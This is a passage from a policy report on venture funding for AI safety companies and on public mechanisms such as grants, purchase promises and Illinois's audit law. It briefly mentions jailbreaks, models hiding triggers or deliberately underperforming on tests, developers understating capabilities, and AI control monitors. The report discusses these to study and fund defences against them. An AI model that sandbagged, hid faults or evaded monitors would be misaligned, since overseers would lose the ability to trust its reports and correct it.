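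Customers can buy interpretability for reasons that have little to do with safety. Goodfire does basic research and counts alignment among its aims, but a hospital that wants a new medical test has no reason to pay for a way to catch a model deceiving its developers. Private investment may shift the field toward finding and fixing ordinary faults, only some of which matter for safety.

### Formal verification

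Five formal verification companies announced funding rounds between February and November 2026, totaling about $309 million. Nearly two thirds of this went to Axiom, which raised $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Axiom trains AI models to write their output in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Axiom's investors expect businesses to want such proofs for AI-written code.

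Pramaana Labs, which raised $27 million in June, sells to regulated fields. Its software checks an AI model's answers, such as those to tax questions, against the rules and returns only the ones it can prove correct, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). &Truth raised $70 million in October, before it had a product on sale. It plans to turn business requirements into formal specifications and then prove that software meets them, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

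Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million in November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*. Its chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads Vyper, a programming language for blockchain software. In 2021 Cooper accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper's compiler, and in July 2023 attackers exploited the flaw to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, offered to help prove the compiler correct, and the two later founded Sequent. Curve was its first paying customer.

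Safe Intelligence comes closer to verifying AI itself. For example, where a developer might test an AI autopilot by having it land in the light of one sunset, the company's software checks the whole range of lighting changes a sunset could produce. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, launched the company in 2021, and it later raised £4.15 million, according to Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*.

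Most of the other companies verify ordinary software or individual answers. Their work could make the systems around an AI model harder to attack, but Kim (2026) points out in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that a proof covers only the requirement someone wrote down. Nobody can yet write "this model has no harmful aims" in a form a computer could check.

### Testing and security

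Alice, an Israeli company, raised $140 million in August 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital. Under its old name, ActiveFence, it spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet. It now uses that archive to attack AI models before their release, for customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026) in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*. Its testers look for behaviour the developer did not intend and for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

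Alice had raised $140 million before this round. It is an established company that changed direction when AI developers began to need its skills. A researcher who looked only at new startups would miss such changes.

Smaller AI security companies have found investors too, including Mindgard, a spinout of Lancaster University that raised £3 million from IQ Capital and Lakestar.

### Verifying AI claims, and alignment theory

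Lucid Computing, a fifteen-person company, raised $13 million in November 2026. Its software uses protected areas of memory in modern server chips to produce a cryptographic receipt each time a model runs. The receipt records which model ran, the results of any required checks, and the state of the machine. A developer could use these receipts to show that the model it offers the public is the one it tested. But the receipts cover only chips that their owners have enrolled, so they could not reveal a secret data centre, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

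One small investor paid $249,992 for 0.24 percent of Lucid, which implies a valuation of about $104 million. For that investment to return 27 times its value, as the two successes did in the earlier example of a venture fund, Lucid would have to be worth $2.8 billion, or more if it sold new shares in the meantime. Lucid now earns its money from engineering services and renting out computing. Its investors are presumably counting on regulators or large customers to require proof.

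Attestable, an Israeli company that works on zero-knowledge proofs, raised $20 million in November 2025. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so an AI developer could prove to a government or a rival that it was following agreed security rules while keeping its model secret. According to Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, the company's first goal is to protect AI developers from theft, and developers already have a strong reason to pay for that protection.

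None of these companies works mainly on alignment theory, though a few small ones elsewhere may. Investors have backed AI developers that make safety their stated purpose, such as Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in September 2024. But buying shares in such a company is mostly a bet on the AI system it hopes to build.

### Did public money come first?

For each of the thirteen companies, it is unconfirmed whether a public grant or state contract came before the first private round. The table lists any publicly funded research behind each company that was mentioned in funding announcements or press reports.

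| Company | Round | Lead investors | Publicly funded research before the first private round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $50 million, April 2025; $150 million, February 2026 | Menlo Ventures; B Capital | Not established; staff came from AI developers and universities |
| Resect AI | $25 million | Not established | Not established |
| Axiom | $200 million, March 2026 | Menlo Ventures | Not established |
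| &Truth | $70 million, October 2026 | Undisclosed | Yes, a founder's laboratory at the National University of Singapore, and probably another's at Stanford |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million, June 2026 | Khosla Ventures | Not established |
| Midas | $10 million, February 2026 | Valor Equity Partners, Nova Global | Not established |
| Sequent | $2.2 million, November 2026 | Frachtis, Metaplanet | Probably, because Kumar co-created CakeML, a university project on provably correct software |
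| Logos Research | Sum not established | Khosla Ventures | Yes, at Imperial College London |
| Safe Intelligence | £4.15 million | Amadeus Capital Partners | Yes, decades of research at Imperial College London |
| Alice | $140 million, August 2026 | Apax Digital | Not established |
| Mindgard | £3 million | IQ Capital, Lakestar | Yes, at Lancaster University |
| Lucid Computing | $13 million, November 2026 | Not established | Not established |
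| Attestable | $20 million, November 2025 | TLV Partners, Altimeter Capital | Unclear; one founder came from RAND, a non-profit that advises the US government |

A company that grew out of a university laboratory may well exist because public money paid for its founders' training and early research, as it did for many neurotechnology startups. That doesn't make the laboratory a funding signal, since investors in Safe Intelligence, for example, need not have known or cared who funded Lomuscio's work over the decades.

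Investors mention other reasons for their decisions. TLV Partners agreed to invest in Attestable five days after one of its partners met the founders at a baseball game, and the partner credited the founders' way of thinking about AI security. Singapore's government office for digital industry welcomed &Truth in the same announcement as the funding, after the investors had decided, though it may also have offered help earlier.

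Even a complete table of funded companies would be weak evidence of whether grants attract investors, because it would leave out every company that failed to raise money. Suppose there are 100 AI safety startups, 30 of them with public grants. If 20 percent of the grant winners and 10 percent of the others raise venture capital, six grant winners and seven others get funded. Most of the funded companies would have no grant, even though grant winners were twice as likely to raise venture capital.

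A few cases can still show that investors will fund a direction and who they expect the customers to be. One confirmed case without public money would also disprove the claim that investors always need a public award first. The US government's database of small-business awards and UK Research and Innovation's grant register are both public, so checking the companies and their founders against them would fill many of the gaps.

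### What else could have attracted the investors

Customer demand is the simplest explanation for much of this investment. Alice sells to AI developers. The Amadeus partner who led the investment in Safe Intelligence said that banks and insurers were holding AI back from customers because they feared it was not robust enough. In *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments*, Silverman also describes demand from financial traders who rely on computer code.

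Some of this demand comes indirectly from governments. Mistakes in tax or medicine are expensive partly because of the law, and Pramaana, which is backed by Khosla, Accel and four other investors (Pramaana Labs, 2026), chose such fields for that reason. Public rules may have attracted more private money here than public grants have, and laws requiring audits of AI developers could add to the demand.

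Investors' concern for safety is a second explanation, but mostly for the small rounds. Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, co-led Sequent's $2.2 million round. Lucid's backers include Juniper, Lionheart Ventures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Generalist firms led the largest rounds, and the same firms appear repeatedly. Menlo led rounds in both Goodfire and Axiom, and Pulse 2.0's *Axiom* also lists B Capital as an investor in Axiom. &Truth may be an exception, since it said its $70 million came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital but didn't name them.

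Some safety-minded investors may accept a lower return because they value the research. If so, a public programme could attract them with a smaller subsidy than ordinary funds would need. Metaplanet and Lionheart also hold stakes in Anthropic, whose rise in value has probably given them more to invest. Their interest in these companies may therefore depend more on the AI boom than on any government programme.

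AI companies are a third influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable when the company invested in Goodfire. Anthropic's backing might reassure other investors more than a government panel would, because Anthropic knows the technology and put in its own money. But its opinion is hardly independent, since Menlo, which led the round, is a major investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic could benefit from Goodfire's tools whether or not Goodfire made a profit.

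Better AI models are probably the main cause of private investment in formal verification. Ilya Sergey, now a co-founder of &Truth, used Claude to help verify a safety check in Move, a language for blockchain contracts. The work took 27 working days, against an estimated five or six months without AI, according to slides from Lean (2026). That is four or five times faster. &Truth claims a far larger gain of 10,000-fold, with 100-fold from AI and another 100-fold from its own methods, but its announcement gave no test results to support this.

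Larger projects also point to a sharp fall in costs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that each program does only one thing at a time. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify old code in critical infrastructure, where AI could cut years of work to days. RAND, a non-profit, is funding the project to show that the method works at commercial scale, which under the prototyping account would be a government's role.

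AI progress was also one reason ARIA moved into security software. Midas' *World's Leading Mathematicians Unveil Platform to Transform AI from Plausible to Provable* and Axiom's funding round both preceded ARIA's May 2026 offer to pay for such software. The government and the investors were probably responding to the same improvement in AI models.

### Where specialists would put the money

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues gives a rough idea of which directions private investors neglect. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. The 53 who responded rated about five areas each on average, in fields they knew.

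The ratings ran from 1 to 5 on the two questions described earlier, about reducing severe harm (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage) and about what an extra $10 million could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each question.

| Area | Rank of 76 | Score | Closest of the thirteen companies |
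|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 21.3 | None |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2 | 20.2 | None |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 20.2 | Alice, in part |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 19.7 | Goodfire, in part |
| Tests of hacking ability | 5 | 19.1 | None |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 13 | 17.5 | Goodfire |
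| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 49 | 12.5 | Lucid Computing |
| Defence against jailbreaks and similar attacks | 51 | 12.2 | Alice |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 11.8 | Safe Intelligence |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 60 | 10.9 | Goodfire |

Of the research areas that specialists ranked highest, private investors fund applied interpretability but few of the others. The survey did not ask how much money each area already had, so a high rank does not prove that an area is neglected. However, O'Brien and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities are underfunded relative to their importance. AI developers, non-profits and government institutes do most of this testing, although some companies sell it, including Irregular, an Israeli firm that simulates attacks.

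The low rank of formal verification should be interpreted cautiously because the survey asked about verifying AI systems, whereas Axiom and Sequent mostly verify other software. The answers also predate the AI-written proofs of 2026, and a researcher asked today what $10 million could achieve might rate the area much higher. Specialists disagreed strongly about some related areas, including the analysis of circuits inside models. Only six or seven people rated that area, so one or two replies could have moved it many places.

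Private investment may suit some important areas where $10 million would make little difference, such as the security of model weights and confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a chip processes it. Attestable and Lucid work on these problems and have each raised more than $10 million. If venture funds keep paying for such expensive engineering, a small public budget could go to testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

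The case for public funding is clearest for research on detecting hidden abilities, which are harmful things a model can do that ordinary tests miss, including when the model deliberately underperforms. Sixteen people rated this area, more than any other, and it ranked sixth. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can have a reason to understate what their models can do, because a dangerous result may bring stricter rules. A startup selling such tests would be asking some of its best customers to pay for results that could lead to stricter rules for them.

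## Ways to draw private money into AI safety, and what each would require

A company that sells tests for hidden abilities in AI models may never earn enough from AI developers to repay its investors. It could still attract private money if someone covered the difference between what the tests cost to develop and what customers will pay.

Suppose an audit tool costs $40 million to develop and has a 25 percent chance of working. If it works, the company can sell 100 audits and make $100,000 on each, or $10 million in total. Investors could expect only $2.5 million back, which leaves a gap of $37.5 million. A government could fill the gap with a grant, by investing alongside private funds on generous terms, or by promising to top up the price of each audit. It could also pass a law requiring developers to buy audits, so that they fill the gap.

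### Grants and published priorities

Some proposals begin with the government naming its research priorities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposed that the National Science and Technology Council name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national AI research plan. The White House budget office would tell agencies to follow the plan, agencies such as DARPA would request money, and Congress would decide whether to provide it. Investors would learn of the priority long before any laboratory received funding.

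Such lists can also have no effect. The 2019 version of the plan and a national commission in 2021 both recommended more federal spending on interpretability, but the memo's author had seen little progress since. In July 2025 the White House called for an interpretability programme but set no budget for it. Britain launched its alignment fund a week later, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described as another endorsement of the problem's legitimacy. Two such statements in a week may persuade a researcher to change fields, but they don't help an investor judge which company will succeed. The energy investors Howell interviewed mostly ignored even awards to particular companies.

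In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked the US government for a common technical standard that could matter more to investors. Most leading American developers let outsiders see only what their models produce, so a startup cannot be sure of getting the access its product needs. Bau and colleagues think this uncertainty holds back large investments in interpretability. Under their proposed standard, outsiders could run their own code beside a model inside a secure system and study the model's calculations without being able to copy its weights. They also asked for dedicated computing and sustained funding for Bau's own project, which already works this way.

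The proposers would benefit from the proposal, since McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire and a third co-author helped found Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI models. Goodfire raised both of its large rounds after they wrote the proposal, while the largest American developers still kept their best models closed. So closed models did not stop investors from backing the field's leading company, though they may have kept smaller companies from starting.

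Tom Milton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that very little money could go a long way in verifying AI claims. He estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on the tools an international agreement would need, and that about 15 engineers work on them full time. He argues that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops these tools, and acknowledges that he is "talking our own book".

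If his count is right, money may be easier to find than people. At £200,000 a year for each engineer, £10 million would pay for 25 engineers for two years, more than now work in the field. Some of the money would probably go to higher pay at first, unless the programme recruited from cybersecurity. Milton also suggests that the UK AI Security Institute attack existing prototypes, which would cost almost nothing. It could, for example, try to disguise the training of a new model as ordinary use of a finished one. The results would give investors evidence on whether the prototypes work.

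*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of priorities. It describes four levels of confidence that an audit can provide, from today's best practice to ruling out serious deception by the company. The upper two are not yet feasible, partly because an auditor can hardly prove that nobody has left anything out. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper calls on governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund ways of proving how a company used its chips, equipment that detects changes to a system, and independent teams that try to fool both. A startup could provide any of these, so the list is more useful to an investor than the word "interpretability" in a national plan. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that perform or insure such audits, and they too would gain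 from a larger market.

Grants suit these subjects because small, early grants have the best record of attracting venture capital, and an agency can name the problem without choosing the product. For the audit tool, though, a grant would have to cover $37.5 million of the cost, and private investors would supply only the remaining $2.5 million.

### Investing alongside private funds

Milton asks for grants, but one of his arguments is a case for the government owning shares. He says every AI data centre might one day contain verification equipment, and the companies that supply it could become very valuable. A government that paid for the early work through a co-investment fund would share in that value.

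Co-investment works when a product's expected revenue nearly covers its cost. If banks and hospitals also wanted the audit tool, for example, success might bring in $120 million instead of $10 million, and investors could expect $30 million from a $40 million project. If the state paid half the cost and took a third of the shares, private investors would put in $20 million for shares worth $20 million on average. The state would expect to lose $10 million, and would attract two private dollars for each dollar of expected loss.

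The same terms would fail for the original tool, because investors would put in $20 million to get back $2.5 million even if the state paid half and took no shares. Co-investment is therefore plausible for security companies and for interpretability companies with commercial customers. A fund that has to find private partners would probably choose the work most useful to those customers, whatever its stated purpose.

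Verification equipment is a harder case because its market depends on diplomacy. If governments never agree to limit or inspect AI development, few data centres will need it. The technology is also uncertain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, experts' estimates for building checks into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Because governments can negotiate an agreement and private investors cannot, the state has good reason to carry more of the risk than in an ordinary co-investment, though its money would then be close to a grant.

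### Promising to buy

Two proposals include an advance market commitment for AI safety, but neither specifies a price or quantity. The Federation of American Scientists lists it as a tool for interpretability, along with prizes, tax credits and federal agencies acting as "buyer of first resort". Delaney's *AI safety prizes* more specifically suggests promising to buy a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to running finished models and prevent anyone from training new ones there. No government or donor appears to have made such a commitment yet.

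In the audit tool example, the company has a one in four chance of success, so it needs $160 million if the tool works to recover its $40 million. Sales would bring in $10 million, and the government would have to add a top-up of $150 million, or $1.5 million per audit. Because the government pays only if the tool works, its expected cost is a quarter of that, or $37.5 million, the same as for the grant. Any mixture of grant and top-up, such as $10 million in advance and $1.1 million per audit, would have the same expected cost.

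| Design | Private money at the start | Public cost if the tool fails | Public cost if it works | Expected public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $2.5 million | $37.5 million | $37.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Promise to top up each audit | $40 million | $0 | $150 million | $37.5 million |
| Grant of $10 million plus a smaller top-up | $30 million | $10 million | $120 million | $37.5 million |

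The promise brings in sixteen times as much private money as the grant, but each funds one $40 million attempt at the same tool. A ministry that judged its programmes by private investment would prefer the promise, even though researchers would do no more work under it than under the grant.

The main differences are who takes the risk and who picks the team. Under a promise, investors do both, so they have a strong reason to be careful. A team that knows it has only a 10 percent chance of success would lose $24 million on average by pursuing the promise, but only $1.5 million by taking the grant and adding $2.5 million of its own. The promise therefore deters weak teams without a panel having to identify them.

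Investors charge for taking that risk. If the work takes three years and they want 18 percent a year, roughly the average return on US venture funds that Xiao cited, the top-up would have to rise to about $2.5 million per audit. For a government that can borrow at 4 percent, the promise's expected cost in today's money would then be about $56 million, compared with about $38 million for the grant. The promise would be better value only if officials would have given the grant to a team with less than about a 17 percent chance of success.

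Delaney argues that paying later suits donors whose wealth is in fast-growing AI companies. If their shares double in value before the payment is due, the payment takes half as many shares. A reader of his essay replied that this helps only if the donor expects better returns than the developer does, because otherwise the developer will want twice as much for waiting.

Doubt about the promise also makes it more expensive. If investors in the simple example thought there was a one in five chance that a later government would refuse to pay, the top-up would have to rise from $1.5 million to almost $1.9 million. Setting the money aside with a third party, as the vaccine donors did with the World Bank, would reduce that doubt. Even so, few small teams could raise $40 million against a promise, so Delaney suggests combining advance payments with later ones.

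### What a buyer could specify

Mathematical proofs of software are the easiest product to specify. The buyer states a property, such as "this program never reads memory it does not own", in a formal language, and a computer checks the proof, though somebody still has to choose the right property. Public money is also least needed here, because venture funds already back several such companies. A government might do better to promise payment for proofs that few private customers want. Brundage and colleagues suggest verifying the equipment that auditors would rely on, such as a device that lets a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre and lets no commands in.

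Delaney thinks verifying AI computing is the most promising subject for such payments, because engineers can say in detail what they need. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that owners could add to existing data centres to record how much power each chip uses and how much data the chips exchange, and to reveal any tampering. The meters could not show what the chips were calculating, but training a large model keeps many chips in constant contact, so the pattern of readings might be enough to tell training from ordinary use.

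A buyer could set a price per chip, a maximum error rate, and a period during which professional attackers must fail to fool the device. The attackers would need to be highly skilled, because a state that wanted to cheat would use its intelligence services. The greater weakness of a top-up is that it is paid only when somebody buys a device, and hardly anyone would buy one without an agreement between governments. A government could avoid this problem by buying the first devices itself and installing them in public computing centres. Milton similarly suggests using British data centres as test sites.

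Interpretability tools are harder to specify, but a buyer can plant a fault in a model and see whether a tool finds it. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in a public model and asked entrants to work out what it was. A purchase commitment would need many such models, because a tool would have to find the fault in 29 models in a row before a buyer could be 95 percent confident that it finds at least nine in ten faults. The set would also need models without faults, or a tool that reported a fault every time would pass.

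Even a perfect score would show only that the tool finds the kinds of fault testers know how to plant. Faults that arise by accident in training, or that a capable model conceals, may look different. The methods also change quickly. Delaney notes that one leading technique, which breaks a model's activity into separate features, has already lost favour, and that a contest built around a particular approach could be out of date within a year. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that standard measures of interpretability may be premature, although its proposals for federal purchasing need some way to rank models by interpretability.

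Research on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm, falls somewhere in between. Delaney suggests paying for a weaker model that catches a stronger one's harmful actions at a set rate while using no more than a set amount of compute. This test has the same weakness as planted faults, because testers would train the stronger model to misbehave, but the buyer can at least specify the test in writing.

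Nobody can do the same for alignment theory. A buyer could offer to pay for a proof of a stated theorem and check the proof by computer, but the hard part is knowing whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real AI systems. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution in enough detail. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a varied panel of researchers agrees that the problem is solved, but expects progress to come in small steps that such a prize would not reward. Theorists need salaries more than a distant reward, so grants suit them better.

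### Products built to pass the test

Once money depends on a test, companies work on passing it. Brundage and colleagues call this one of the two main dangers for audit standards, along with the fact that standards take years to revise while AI changes within months. The defences they propose include keeping the test questions secret, planting marked material that would reveal whether a developer had trained a model on the questions, and letting auditors choose their own methods.

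A purchase commitment has trouble with all of these. The developer needs to know three years ahead what it must deliver, so the specification can't be entirely secret or change very often. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kind of test and keep the test models private. The buyer would need a steady supply of new test models, because each becomes less useful once a company has seen it.

The vaccine donors could also rely on countries not to order a vaccine they did not want. That safeguard is much weaker for audit tools because an AI developer, unlike a health ministry that wants the vaccine that works best, may prefer the tool that finds the fewest problems. If developers chose which qualifying tool to buy, a top-up could reward the most lenient one. It would be safer to let regulators or insurers choose, or to pay extra for faults that a tool finds and others later confirm.

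### Safety research that also improves AI

Much interpretability research makes AI more useful. The Federation of American Scientists argues that it would help developers correct outdated facts, remove memorised secrets and block jailbreaks, which would let the government use AI more widely. Bau and colleagues point out that researchers extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters.

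Whether this is a drawback depends on why someone wants the research. A finance ministry would welcome better products. Someone who fears that AI is improving faster than people can control it would want to know how much of a subsidy went towards speeding up that improvement. Because commercial uses attract private investors, a programme judged by the private money it drew would tend to move away from work such as detecting deception.

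A government could limit this by paying for particular uses of a tool instead of the tool in general. A top-up on each independent audit rewards a company for auditing, while a general grant for interpretability may pay for a better chatbot. Power meters for data centres raise the problem least because they don't make models more capable. Proof tools raise it more because AI companies can use them to train models that write better software.

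### Laws that create customers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, will create demand for audits without a subsidy. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give auditors all the material they reasonably need and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

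For an investor, a legal audit requirement resembles a purchase promise in which the customers supply the money. It also lasts as long as the law does, whereas a top-up for 100 audits ends with the hundredth. The weakness is that there may be few customers. If ten developers meet both thresholds, the company in the example would need ten years to sell 100 audits, even if it won every contract, and it would have to make $1.6 million on each. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so a developer that cared only about cost might refuse to pay much more than that for one, but bad publicity would probably deter most developers from skipping audits.

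The audits may not require new tools. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement relatively modest because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer can therefore limit what is audited by committing to less in its framework. Some frameworks say only that the company "may" consult outside experts, which an auditor can't check. The Center wants Illinois to issue guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, and other states to set standards for the frameworks.

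Much of the money spent on audits may also go to organisations that venture funds cannot buy into. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the law, says many people expect developers to use the four big accounting firms. He adds that developers might also turn to non-profit research groups such as METR, Transluce and AVERI. Startups could still sell software to these auditors, much as specialist companies do to accountants.

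Industry groups objected that the law came too early because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The Center replied that the 2028 start leaves time to develop both, and that the law will speed this up. The objection still has some force. Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. In a small field, a sudden rise in demand could raise prices and lower quality before it attracts new companies.

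Governments can create buyers in gentler ways. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits before a government buys AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, though some developers do not sell to governments. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a proposal posted by the Minnesota House of Representatives, would have the state license private verifiers and let AI companies seek certification voluntarily. To encourage companies to pay for certification, the state might protect those that are certified from some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues think that giving broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off, because companies would have less reason to prevent harm.

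Insurers could have a similar effect by charging unaudited companies more for coverage. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, said insurers and investors could push developers into audits, according to Fortune (2026). One of AVERI's funders is an AI insurer.

Investors also have to judge whether a law will last. Supporters of audits failed to get them into the final California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois law partly protects the audit market, since a developer can follow federal rules instead only if those rules also require independent audits. That protection would disappear if Congress overrode state laws altogether.

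So far there is no clear sign that investors have responded to the Illinois law. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 from donors that included the investment firm Sympatico Ventures, but this was charitable money and came six months before the governor signed the law. The closest thing to a response is in the wider market for AI governance. *Disseqt AI Raises $8M for Enterprise AI Agent Control* (Blake, 2026) reports that companies in that market raised about $410 million in 15 deals between early September and early November 2026, but that total can't show a change without a figure for the months before July. Blake links the $8 million raised by Disseqt, a Dublin company, to the European Union's AI Act, and Disseqt's customers are businesses that use AI agents, not the developers the Illinois law covers.

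A clearer answer should be possible before the audits begin, because companies will need money in 2027 to have tools ready for 2028. If the law matters to investors, startups that sell to large AI developers or their auditors should raise more in 2027 than similar startups that sell compliance software to ordinary businesses.
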